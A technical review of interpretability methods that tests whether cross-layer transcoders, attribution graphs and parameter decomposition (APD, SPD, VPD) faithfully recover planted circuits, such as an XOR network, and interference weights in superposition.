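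Per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time a feature is repeated in another layer. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with per-layer transcoders, they found a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder needed latents only in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. Shorter paths are easier to read, and they also break less often, because one missing latent in a chain of seven cuts off everything before it.

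In a multi-step circuit, by contrast, one layer computes an intermediate feature, and a later layer reads it and computes something new from it. Lange and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by comparing the directions in which the layers write. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the later layer can't merely be strengthening the same feature, so it must be taking a separate step. This test works best without superposition. When features overlap, the directions of two separate steps may be far from perpendicular, and a researcher has to decide how much overlap to allow.

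The Copenhagen prompt seems to involve both. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then strengthen each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the language model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt. They can't tell whether it does, because nobody planted the circuit and its true steps are unknown.

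### The XOR circuit

The planted network of Lange and colleagues computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention, and the researchers set its weights by hand. Layer 0 computes four intermediate values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

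g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d, so the sum reaches 2 only if both XORs are true. Here are two inputs worked through:

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | e + f + g + h − 1 | i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
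| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values from a to i has its own subspace of the residual stream, so this is another test with a known mechanism but no superposition. It does contain two real steps, because the intermediate values are perpendicular to i and nothing writes i without the neuron in layer 1.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. They standardised the activations so that errors in both layers counted equally. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough latents and a strong enough sparsity penalty, no latent in layer 1 was active on any input.

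Eight latents in layer 0 of the CLT perform the whole computation as a lookup table. Four of them each respond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and set all the intermediate and final values directly. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. The CLT therefore computes e to i directly from a to d, without the planted network's second step, in which e to h determine i.

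One layer is enough for this because a single threshold can check all four inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 on the first input in the table and 0 on the other 15. Four such latents, one for each case where i is true, sum to i without using e through h.

The lookup table also changes the first step. In the planted network, e depends only on a and b, but a latent that detects a complete input and writes e makes e depend on c and d as well. This makes no difference on the 16 training inputs, much as the memorised latent in Olah's absolute-value test was correct on the repeated input.

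The per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the second step. The transcoder for layer 1 had nonzero input weights only for e to h and was active only on the four true inputs, like the planted neuron. Its design did not guarantee this. The residual stream still carries a to d at layer 1, so this transcoder could also have learned a lookup table.

### An intervention that reveals the missing step

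Obvious interventions would not expose the CLT's mistake. Suppose a researcher takes the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and removes everything its lookup latent writes. This directly removes the latent's contribution to i, so i disappears. If the researcher removes only what the latent writes to layer 0, e and h disappear, and the original neuron in layer 1 outputs 0. Both results fit the CLT's direct connection from the latent to i, although the planted circuit has no such connection.

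Ameisen and colleagues describe a general form of this problem. When they change a latent and hold the attention patterns fixed, the experiment will almost certainly confirm the latent's direct connections, because these are fixed linear effects. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as whether a change in A that affects B goes on to affect C.

Lange and colleagues therefore recommend interrupting what one layer passes to the next. On the same input, a researcher could set h to 0 after layer 0 writes it. The planted neuron then computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the answer changes to false. The CLT would still give 1, because all its active latents read the original inputs. Comparing slopes, as in Jacobian matching, would show the same error, because the slope of i with respect to h is 1 in the planted layer and 0 in the CLT.

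### What a latent pays to write further

Lange and colleagues argue that the training loss favours such shortcuts. Training a CLT discourages active latents, but does little to discourage an active latent from writing to more layers. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't discourage the extra writing at all. The tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is λ tanh(k‖D‖a) for a latent with activity a, where D concatenates the vectors the latent writes to each layer. This penalty does rise with the length of D, but writing equally strongly to N layers instead of one multiplies that length by only √N.

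The tanh makes the extra cost smaller still. Take a strongly active latent with k‖D‖a = 2, and suppose that the CLT also has to produce an equally strong output in a later layer:

| How the CLT produces the later output | Total penalty | Extra penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It doesn't | 0.964λ | – |
| The same latent writes to both layers | 0.993λ | 0.029λ |
| A second latent reads and writes at the later layer | 1.928λ | 0.964λ |

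Reusing the first latent increases the sparsity penalty by about 3% as much as adding another latent would. For a weakly active latent, with k‖D‖a = 0.1, the figure is about 41%.

In the XOR circuit, the possible saving is modest. Copying the five planted neurons would take an average of 1.25 active latents per input, one in layer 0 and a quarter of one in layer 1. A complete lookup table would have a latent for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. The table would average 1 active latent per input with per-layer transcoders, which still need a latent for i, and 0.75 with a CLT. Skipping layer 1 therefore saves a quarter of an active latent per input.

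The trained CLT was not that sparse, however. Lange and colleagues tuned it to an average of two active latents, and their per-layer transcoders also reached perfect reconstruction with two. Any set of per-layer transcoders is a CLT whose latents write nothing to later layers, so the CLT could have represented the faithful solution with the same number of active latents. That number therefore can't explain why training arrived at the shortcut. The exact penalty might explain it, or training may find shortcuts more easily. The experiment clearly shows that a CLT can skip a step, but it gives weaker support for the proposed reason.

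### Sixteen inputs, and inputs outside the training data

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs and may be infeasible for larger problems. The same design with n XORs needs 2n + 1 neurons, but a lookup table needs a latent for each of the 2ⁿ true inputs. That is 4 latents for two XORs, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The incentive to use a lookup table also shrinks. If all inputs are equally common, the final neuron is active on only one input in 2ⁿ, so skipping it saves less as n grows. But ordinary text is far from uniform, so a CLT could still use shortcuts for its most common patterns.

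One commenter on the forum post about the experiment asked whether it matters that the CLT has only one layer, since a one-layer CLT can be correct on this task. Lange replied that no one-layer CLT can be faithful here, because the real circuit has two steps. Researchers use a CLT to learn how the original model solved the task, so perfect reconstruction isn't the goal.

Another commenter cared about faithfulness only because an unfaithful circuit might lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Such a test would compare the values of i. The table does this for the planted network and the four-latent lookup table described above, which is a hand-made version and not the trained CLT:

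| a, b, c, d | i in the planted network | i from the lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −0.8, 0.9, −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the last input, e is ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 and the other intermediate values are 0, so the planted neuron outputs 1. In the lookup table, the highest sum before the threshold is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the table outputs 0, and a researcher who trusted it would make the wrong prediction.

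The second row shows that an unfamiliar input doesn't always distinguish the two versions. As long as every input lies between −1 and 1, both equal ReLU(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3). The trained CLT has different weights and might fail sooner, but if it matched the circuit's output in that range, that would be little evidence that it keeps the circuit's steps.

Lange made a similar point in reply to the commenter. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, although their circuits differ. Lange therefore regards faithfulness as a stronger requirement than correct predictions on new inputs, but welcomed the proposed test. The disagreement is partly about what circuits are for. People who only want to predict behaviour can ignore a difference that never affects the output, but it matters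 to anyone who plans to edit or monitor an intermediate step. For the latter, setting h to 0 matters even on ordinary inputs.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs tend to skip steps, they should shift activity towards early layers, because latents there can write to the most layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by comparing a CLT with matched per-layer transcoders. They trained both on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. They also trained the per-layer transcoders together on one summed loss, as they did the CLT. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

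This rules out the activations as the cause of the imbalance. It doesn't show that the CLT skipped any steps, because a CLT that worked as intended would also be most active in early layers. If a feature appears in layer 0 and ten later layers repeat it, the CLT should represent it once, in layer 0. Lange and colleagues recognise that a persistent feature and a shortcut can look identical.

The number of layers a latent writes to also doesn't show whether a transcoder keeps a circuit's steps. *fmxcoders* (2026) finds that in standard crosscoders, whose latents span several layers, the decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers effectively drive each latent's activity on average.

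On Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues measured how much latents in each layer contributed to the most likely next token. They used up to 60 prompts, a mixture of memorised passages, prompts they had written and ordinary text. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, latents in layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all of it. The researchers used existing transcoders from separate projects, so other differences in training may have contributed to this result.

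They then looked for a particular step that the CLT had missed. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The per-layer graph has two important groups of latents near the output. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb in the same tense.

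The verb latents aren't specific to the licence. They were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered these latents in the negative direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The result was similar with a licence they had made up.

The CLT had no counterpart to these latents. It had a latent that promotes "sell" and another that responds to the commas in the list, but both drew mainly on latents in layers 0 and 1, many of which identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere. A reader of the CLT graph would conclude that Gemma simply recalls the licence. The per-layer graph instead suggests that Gemma uses general grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

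A commenter objected that this might be just one feature the CLT happened to miss. Lange answered that the loss makes such omissions systematic, and that the team was working on more case studies. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version doesn't mention any more case studies, and still calls the evidence from language models preliminary.

One example can't distinguish a systematic bias from an accident. The steering experiment shows that the verb direction affects Gemma's output, which is better evidence than a graph alone. But steering along a direction can change the output even if Gemma doesn't use that direction on this prompt. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may recall the licence from a lookup table, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added a step that doesn't exist.

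The perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues don't show a general disadvantage for CLTs. In their 18-layer model, replacement models built from CLTs and from per-layer transcoders matched the direction of the original model's responses about equally well. The per-layer version had a smaller squared error one layer after the perturbation, but with the largest dictionaries, its error grew slightly faster over the following layers. But these results are averages over many latents, so CLTs could still make serious errors in a few multi-step circuits.

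### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be adding up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, one for each layer, instead of measuring the length of the joined vector. Writing equally strongly to N layers would then count N times as much as writing to one, instead of √N times. They hadn't tried it, but Hansen, who has published CLTs for the Qwen 3 language models, had experimented with it a little and saw little change in how activity was spread over the layers. It also made decoder lengths vary more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. Hansen suggested that a separate penalty on decoder length might help.

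The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. When the strongly active latent in the earlier example writes to a second layer, adding the lengths raises k‖D‖a from 2 to 4. This increases the penalty by 0.035λ instead of 0.029λ, while a separate latent would still add 0.964λ. The new penalty differs much from the old one only for weakly active latents. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder separately would remove the reduced penalty for writing to a second layer, but it would also penalize every repetition of a persistent feature in full, which CLTs are meant to avoid.

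Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Lange and colleagues expect the limit to prevent the longest shortcuts but not all of them. It wouldn't help with the XOR circuit, where the CLT skips only one layer.

They also suggest rewarding latents whose activity follows that of the original neurons in each layer. This suits the XOR circuit, where every planted feature has its own neuron. It could make the results worse under superposition, where a correct latent may not follow any single neuron closely.

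### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small has a partly understood circuit that serves as a test case between a planted circuit and an unknown one. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. Hanna and colleagues (2023) traced much of this ability to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same circuit with per-layer transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover it with a CLT. Because the circuit was learned in training rather than planted, the earlier analysis is at best a partial reference for checking the CLT's results.

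Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 latents, or 49,152 for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Its researchers built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the latents with the greatest effect on the ten most likely continuations. They then ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and measured how strongly each latent promoted every possible ending by summing the latent's outputs to later layers and taking the dot product of that sum with each number's output direction.

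The CLT found relevant latents, but many didn't behave like the known neurons:

| Latent | Starting years | Numbers it promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest influence on "18" | No clear dependence | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| Narrow greater-than latent | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single-year latent | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Small-number latent | Below 27 | Small numbers, contrary to the task |
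| Parity latent | Odd years | Even numbers |

The first latent would promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. The parity latent is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire thinks it may represent opposites in general. Hanna and colleagues had found nothing similar.

The narrow latents resemble entries in a lookup table, as in the XOR circuit. A set of them could compute greater-than correctly, with each latent covering a few starting years. But the selection method also favours narrow latents, because all of them had to matter for the year 1711. Goodfire suggests combining results from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Its researchers also picked the clearest examples by hand, and noticed that the text a latent responded to most strongly often didn't fit its measured effect. For instance, the single-year latent was active in ordinary text before many numbers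 below 30.

This partially recovers what the latents do, but not how they connect. Goodfire analysed only latents at the last token, where they affect the prediction directly, and didn't test any connections by intervention. The experiment didn't check the steps that a CLT might skip, which carry the starting year to the last token and compare it with the possible endings.

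## Can planted connections be told apart from interference?

A simple way to find how features connect is to read the virtual weight between every pair. When feature directions overlap, these weights differ from the planted connections, even if the researcher knows every direction exactly.

### Nine connections from one edge

Let A be the table of true connections in a planted circuit, where the entry in row i and column j is the strength with which feature j drives feature i. Let the columns of W be the features' unit directions. A layer can apply A to features stored along these directions with the weight matrix

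M = W A Wᵀ

From right to left, Wᵀ reads the features from the activation vector, A applies the connections, and W writes the results back. The virtual weight from feature j to feature i is wᵢᵀMwⱼ. The table of all virtual weights is therefore

WᵀMW = (WᵀW) A (WᵀW) = GAG

where G is the table of overlaps between directions. GAG is guaranteed to equal A only if the directions are perpendicular, because G is then the identity.

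Take three directions in a plane at 120° to each other, so that every overlap is −1/2. The planted circuit has a single edge of strength 1, from feature 1 to feature 2. The virtual weights are:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| To 2 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| To 3 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

One edge has turned into nine connections, one of weight 1, four of −1/2 and four of 1/4. The true edge still stands out, but a weaker one would not. If the circuit also has an edge of strength 0.1 from feature 2 to feature 3, that edge's virtual weight is 0.35. Four false connections are larger in magnitude, between −0.475 and −0.55, so any magnitude cutoff that keeps both true edges also keeps those four.

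The researcher can't undo the mixing even if they know G, because G has no inverse when there are more features than dimensions. In the example, the three directions sum to zero, so w₁ = −w₂ − w₃. A circuit with an edge of 1 from feature 1 to feature 2 therefore has the same M as a circuit with edges of −1 from features 2 and 3 to feature 2. To choose between them, the researcher needs a criterion beyond the weights and directions, such as a preference for fewer edges.

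More features can make this much worse. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and each drives ten others with strength 1. Overlaps are about 0.03, but each of the 100,000 edges adds a little to every virtual weight, which produces noise with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Of the 100 million virtual weights, about 385,000 false ones and 50,000 true ones would exceed 1 in magnitude. A trained network may arrange its weights with less interference than this random construction.

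### Toy models of interference weights

The circuit can work despite false connections. Suppose the layer in the first, single-edge example reads out each feature with a bias of −1/4 and a ReLU. If only feature 1 is active, at a value of 1, the outputs are 0, 3/4 and 0. If only feature 2 or only feature 3 is active, all outputs are 0. The network therefore performs the planted circuit at three-quarters strength, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

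In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for such false connections in trained networks. They started with the small ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. We can view such a network as a circuit that connects every feature to itself. Only one compressed space lies between input and output, so the virtual weights are G instead of GAG, and every off-diagonal entry is interference.

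Their network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. For each virtual weight, they measured how much the loss rose when they set that weight to zero. The histogram of weights looked similar to histograms of how strongly one learned latent promotes each token in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier study of a one-layer language model. They found a second similarity when they retrained the toy network with a different random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

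The match is visual, and the comparison is inexact because the toy histogram pools all features, whereas each language-model histogram shows one latent. Olah and colleagues also stopped training early because this made the toy network look more like the language model. The match makes interference a plausible explanation for the language model's small weights, but it doesn't identify which of them are interference.

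For one latent in the language model, which responds to text in the base64 encoding, the apparently real weights and the apparent interference overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a network on the target

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

with 128 features, a 16-dimensional bottleneck and a constant v of −0.1. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and allowed connections only within a block, each present with probability 0.1 and a strength between 0 and 1. That gives about 205 true connections among 16,384 virtual weights. In the trained network, true and false weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. The settings were hard to find, and the network lost some of the intended behaviour when training ran to convergence.

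Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. One compares the virtual weight with the weight an uncompressed network would have. The other uses the loss measurement described above and treats a weight as real if removing it raises the loss. Both take too much computation for a large model, since ten million latents have 100 trillion virtual weights between them, so they tried simpler scores, such as the weight's size, its average effect on the output feature, and how often the two features are active together. These scores looked more promising when a missed weight counted in proportion to its effect on the loss.

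They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim. That caution is needed for their evidence that language models have the same problem, but not for the GAG calculation.

In a further experiment, they trained a network on two sets of 100 features that were never active at the same time. Virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Training does little to prevent overlaps between the sets, because they never cause an error. Some of the largest virtual weights may therefore join features that never interact, so a weight's size can be misleading.

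### Recovering the planted connections

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 128-feature model and tested how well several methods recovered A. They followed the original description, except that they kept the compressing matrix fixed during training, which made the results more consistent.

Their own method learns a score for each virtual weight. At every step it draws a random number k, keeps approximately the k highest-scoring weights, and reduces the others towards zero. It then adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Because k changes from step to step, the final scores rank all the weights. They also tested expected gradients, which multiplies each weight by the average slope of the loss at random points between zero and the weight's actual value.

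Both methods picked out the true connections far better than the simpler scores did, and expected gradients did best. When Arora and colleagues kept only the top weights in the learned ranking, the loss fell below that of the complete network, so they had removed harmful interference. Testing one weight at a time can miss such interference, because the effect of removing a weight depends on which others remain.

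This is a rare test with both planted connections and known interference, and the results are encouraging. However, the researchers gave the methods the correct feature directions. With SAE or transcoder latents, missing features and errors in the directions would make the task harder. Learning a separate score for each weight, which is practical for the 16,384 weights here, would also be impractical for trillions.

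### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph avoids part of the problem because it covers a single prompt and leaves out latents that are inactive on that prompt. In the three-feature example, if only feature 1 is active, the six connections from features 2 and 3 disappear. Only output 2 is active after the ReLU, so the connections to outputs 1 and 3 disappear too, leaving just the true edge. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs.

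Interference returns when several features are active. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the graph has the true edge of 1 and a false edge of −1/2 from feature 2 to output 2. The false edge isn't in the planted circuit, but it lowers the output from 3/4 to 1/4. The graph correctly describes what the network did on this input, but a score against the planted circuit would count one of its two edges as wrong.

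An attribution graph describes the circuit on only one prompt, so it can't show whether feature 3 would drive feature 2 on another. Averaging the edges over many prompts gives the "average effect" score that Arora and colleagues tested, and that score was much worse at finding true connections than the learned ranking.

Whether researchers should remove interference also depends on their purpose. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. They think research on a model's intentions can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

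### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts with the weight matrix instead of pairs of features. In the three-feature example, this matrix is M = w₂w₁ᵀ, which has rank one, reading along w₁ and writing along w₂. All nine virtual weights are computed from M, so a method that recovered M whole would report one mechanism.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It splits a network's weights into components, each as large as the complete set of weights, and trains them to meet three requirements:

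- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component has low rank and involves few layers.

Faithfulness here is about the weights, so it differs from mechanistic faithfulness. For minimality, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output. It then adds up only the components with the largest effects and trains this sum to match the network. The researcher has to choose how many components to keep.

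The first planted models were the networks of Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions or 40 in ten. Each feature's mechanism is a matrix with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, would find at most two parts in the smaller network, but APD found a component for each of the five features. In both networks the components had nearly perfect directions but were 7% to 11% too short. The smaller network was also hard to decompose, and Braun and colleagues had to change how they estimated the components' effects.

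*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with random removals. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a small function to predict each one's importance g, from 0 to 1, on the current input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. Training penalises high importance and any change in the network's output. The network should still work when any combination of the subcomponents with importance 0 is removed or scaled down.

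This rule can settle the ambiguity in the three-feature example. Since w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, one could also split M into P = −w₂w₂ᵀ and Q = −w₂w₃ᵀ. When only feature 2 is active, all outputs are 0, and they stay at 0 if P and Q are both removed. But removing Q alone raises outputs 1 and 3 to 1/4. Random removals would reveal this change, so SPD would have to treat P and Q as important on this input. The single matrix w₂w₁ᵀ can be scaled down by any amount without changing the output, so SPD should choose it over the split.

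### Results on planted models

Both teams also used the disputed model with 100 ReLU functions and 50 neurons, and versions of it that spread the neurons over several layers. In the table, "similarity" is the average cosine similarity between each true column and the best-matching learned one. "Length" is the learned column's length divided by the true column's.

| Planted model | APD | SPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
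| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Similarity 0.998, length 0.893 | Similarity 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Similarity 0.996, length 0.935 | Similarity 1.000, length 1.010 |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Similarity 1.000, lengths 0.992 and 1.031 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | A component for each function, some with part of a second function | 100 input subcomponents and one shared output component |
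| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | More components that mix two functions | Same pattern, spread over both layers |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled beyond two layers | Same pattern, spread over three layers |

SPD is clearly the more accurate of the two. The cross-layer results are also relevant to the CLT's skipped step, because SPD can assign parts of one function to several layers without moving them all to the first. But each of these functions is a single ReLU step whose neurons are in different layers. In these models, no later layer uses the result of an earlier one, so the results don't show whether SPD would keep both steps of the XOR circuit.

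The similarity score is lenient because it compares each column of W with the same column of the best-matching component, so the undivided W would score a perfect 1. The rank-one limit rules this out for SPD in the five-feature network, where the directions form a pentagon, and plots for both methods show a separate component for each feature. In other networks, a rank-one subcomponent could cover two features with opposite directions and score 1 for both.

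The inputs also make most of these tests easier than the GAG example. Each feature enters on its own coordinate or, in the ReLU models, along one of 100 nearly perpendicular directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The features therefore hardly overlap when they enter the input matrix and are crowded together only in its output. Finding one piece per input in such a matrix doesn't show that the network computes 100 separate functions, and Bhagat and colleagues concluded that the one-layer network probably doesn't.

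Only the identity matrix in the middle of the network has more features than dimensions at both its input and its output. In the five-feature network, SPD split this matrix into two subcomponents that are active on almost every input. This is reasonable, because a two-dimensional identity matrix needs only two rank-one parts. But the split doesn't show which of the 25 virtual weights through the matrix belong to the planted circuit, in which each feature connects only to itself.

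### Should a decomposition keep the interference?

APD and SPD decompose the output matrix of the 50-neuron model differently. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that are always active together and so form a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't known which answer to expect. They favour SPD's because it reproduces the original computation more cleanly, and they attribute APD's result to a poor choice for the number of active components. But when they raised SPD's penalty on importance, SPD also split the matrix into about one subcomponent per function, though its output became less accurate.

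Leakage between functions may explain the disagreement. In the earlier network with six features and four neurons, one active feature gives 2/3 at its own output, and its leakage into the other five has a total squared size of 2/9. If we split the output matrix into six pieces, one per output, and keep only the active feature's piece, we remove this leakage. The squared error is then 2/9 compared with the network's actual output, but compared with the planted function it falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

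SPD trains its subcomponents to reproduce the network's output, which favors preserving leakage. Arora and colleagues instead ranked connections by the loss on the planted task, which let them remove harmful interference. A decomposition can therefore describe the network accurately but isolate the circuit poorly, and researchers should specify in advance which of the two a test scores.

The researchers also supplied information that wouldn't be available for an unknown network. For APD, this included the number of active components. SPD learns that number but needs a suitable penalty, because a single input feature activated many subcomponents when the penalty was too low. Each SPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to group those that form a larger mechanism. They used their knowledge of the planted models to do this and left automatic grouping for later.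 Their results for several layers also depended on the random seed.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks rarely include the worst combination of removals, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added masks that an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The any-combination rule is meant to prevent a lookup table in which each training input has its own made-up component. Such a table could reproduce each output with only that input's component active, but the components would interfere once others were switched on.

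Superposition makes it hard to decide how strictly to apply the rule. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are unimportant on some input, but each shifts the output by 0.01 through interference, half of them up and half down. Uniform random masks typically change the output by about 0.09, but an adversary that removes all the upward shifts and keeps the downward ones changes it by 5. Complete robustness would therefore require treating all 1,000 as important. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no fully satisfactory answer, but they suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make.

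VPD also addresses one way separate circuits can merge. In a construction called ping-pong superposition, 64 circuits share layers of width 21, and only one is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that read from or write to exactly the same neurons, so each group's weights add up to a single rank-one matrix. A penalty on importance alone does not favor separating the circuits in a group, because one subcomponent is active on each input either way.

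VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency. A subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch adds a penalty proportional to n log₂(1 + n). With eight circuits active on 100 tokens each, the total is about 7,720 for the merged version and 5,330 for the separate version. This favours the planted circuits, but Bushnaq and colleagues present the case as an argument and don't report running VPD on it.

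Their published results are for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD split its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were active at each token position. The adversary could still find damaging removals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 with 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 with 80 and 40.2 with 320. Some of this divergence may come from harmless interference, but the researchers think much greater robustness is possible.

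VPD includes an automatic method for grouping subcomponents that are important at the same token position. This method can't detect a circuit whose parts act at different positions, and the researchers rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable without them. The main help SPD received on planted models was grouping by hand, so the automatic method still needs to be tested on such a model.

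*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to small transformers, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention that earlier work found induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a transformer trained on a toy task. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes the four-layer language model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Of the 77 subcomponents found for both prompts together, 69 closely matched ones found for the prompts separately. This consistency is reassuring, but a method could make the same error on every run, and there was no known answer to check the results against.

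### Do mechanisms add up?

All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt this. Suppose a layer has to double two features that the network stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own weight of 2, the weights would sum to 4, so the decomposition has to treat the single weight as one shared component.

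In this case, a shared component may be the right answer. It's less natural when features share a weight only partly. Take the three directions at 120° again, and suppose the layer has to double each feature, so that M is twice the identity. The matrix 2w₁w₁ᵀ is enough to double feature 1, and 2w₂w₂ᵀ and 2w₃w₃ᵀ do the same for the other two. But these three matrices add up to three times the identity. Reducing the coefficient from 2 to 4/3 corrects the sum, but then each feature's own component multiplies it by only 4/3, and the rest comes from the other two components.

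The planted circuit has three separate edges, but no split into one component per feature can be both faithful and sufficient here. SPD would probably treat the matrix as two always-active subcomponents, as it did with the hidden identity. Olah and colleagues suggest that shared weights may sometimes behave more like a maximum than a sum, and they see partial sharing in their 128-feature model, but they don't offer a decomposition method for this. The objection doesn't affect circuits where a sum works, like the one in the first example.

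### The test that hasn't been run

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit from a known amount of interference. The 128-feature model would be a good first test, since its true connections are known and results from other methods are available for comparison.

As of late 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't appear to have published the tests of parameter decomposition that they planned for their fourth-power network. Its input matrix should be straightforward to split into one subcomponent per feature, each writing to that feature's codeword neurons. The output matrix raises the same question as before, because one component per function would leave out the leakage, while a single shared component would keep it. The version that compresses the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions would be a harder test, with overlap at both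 ends of the input matrix, but someone would first have to work out its mechanism to provide an answer key.
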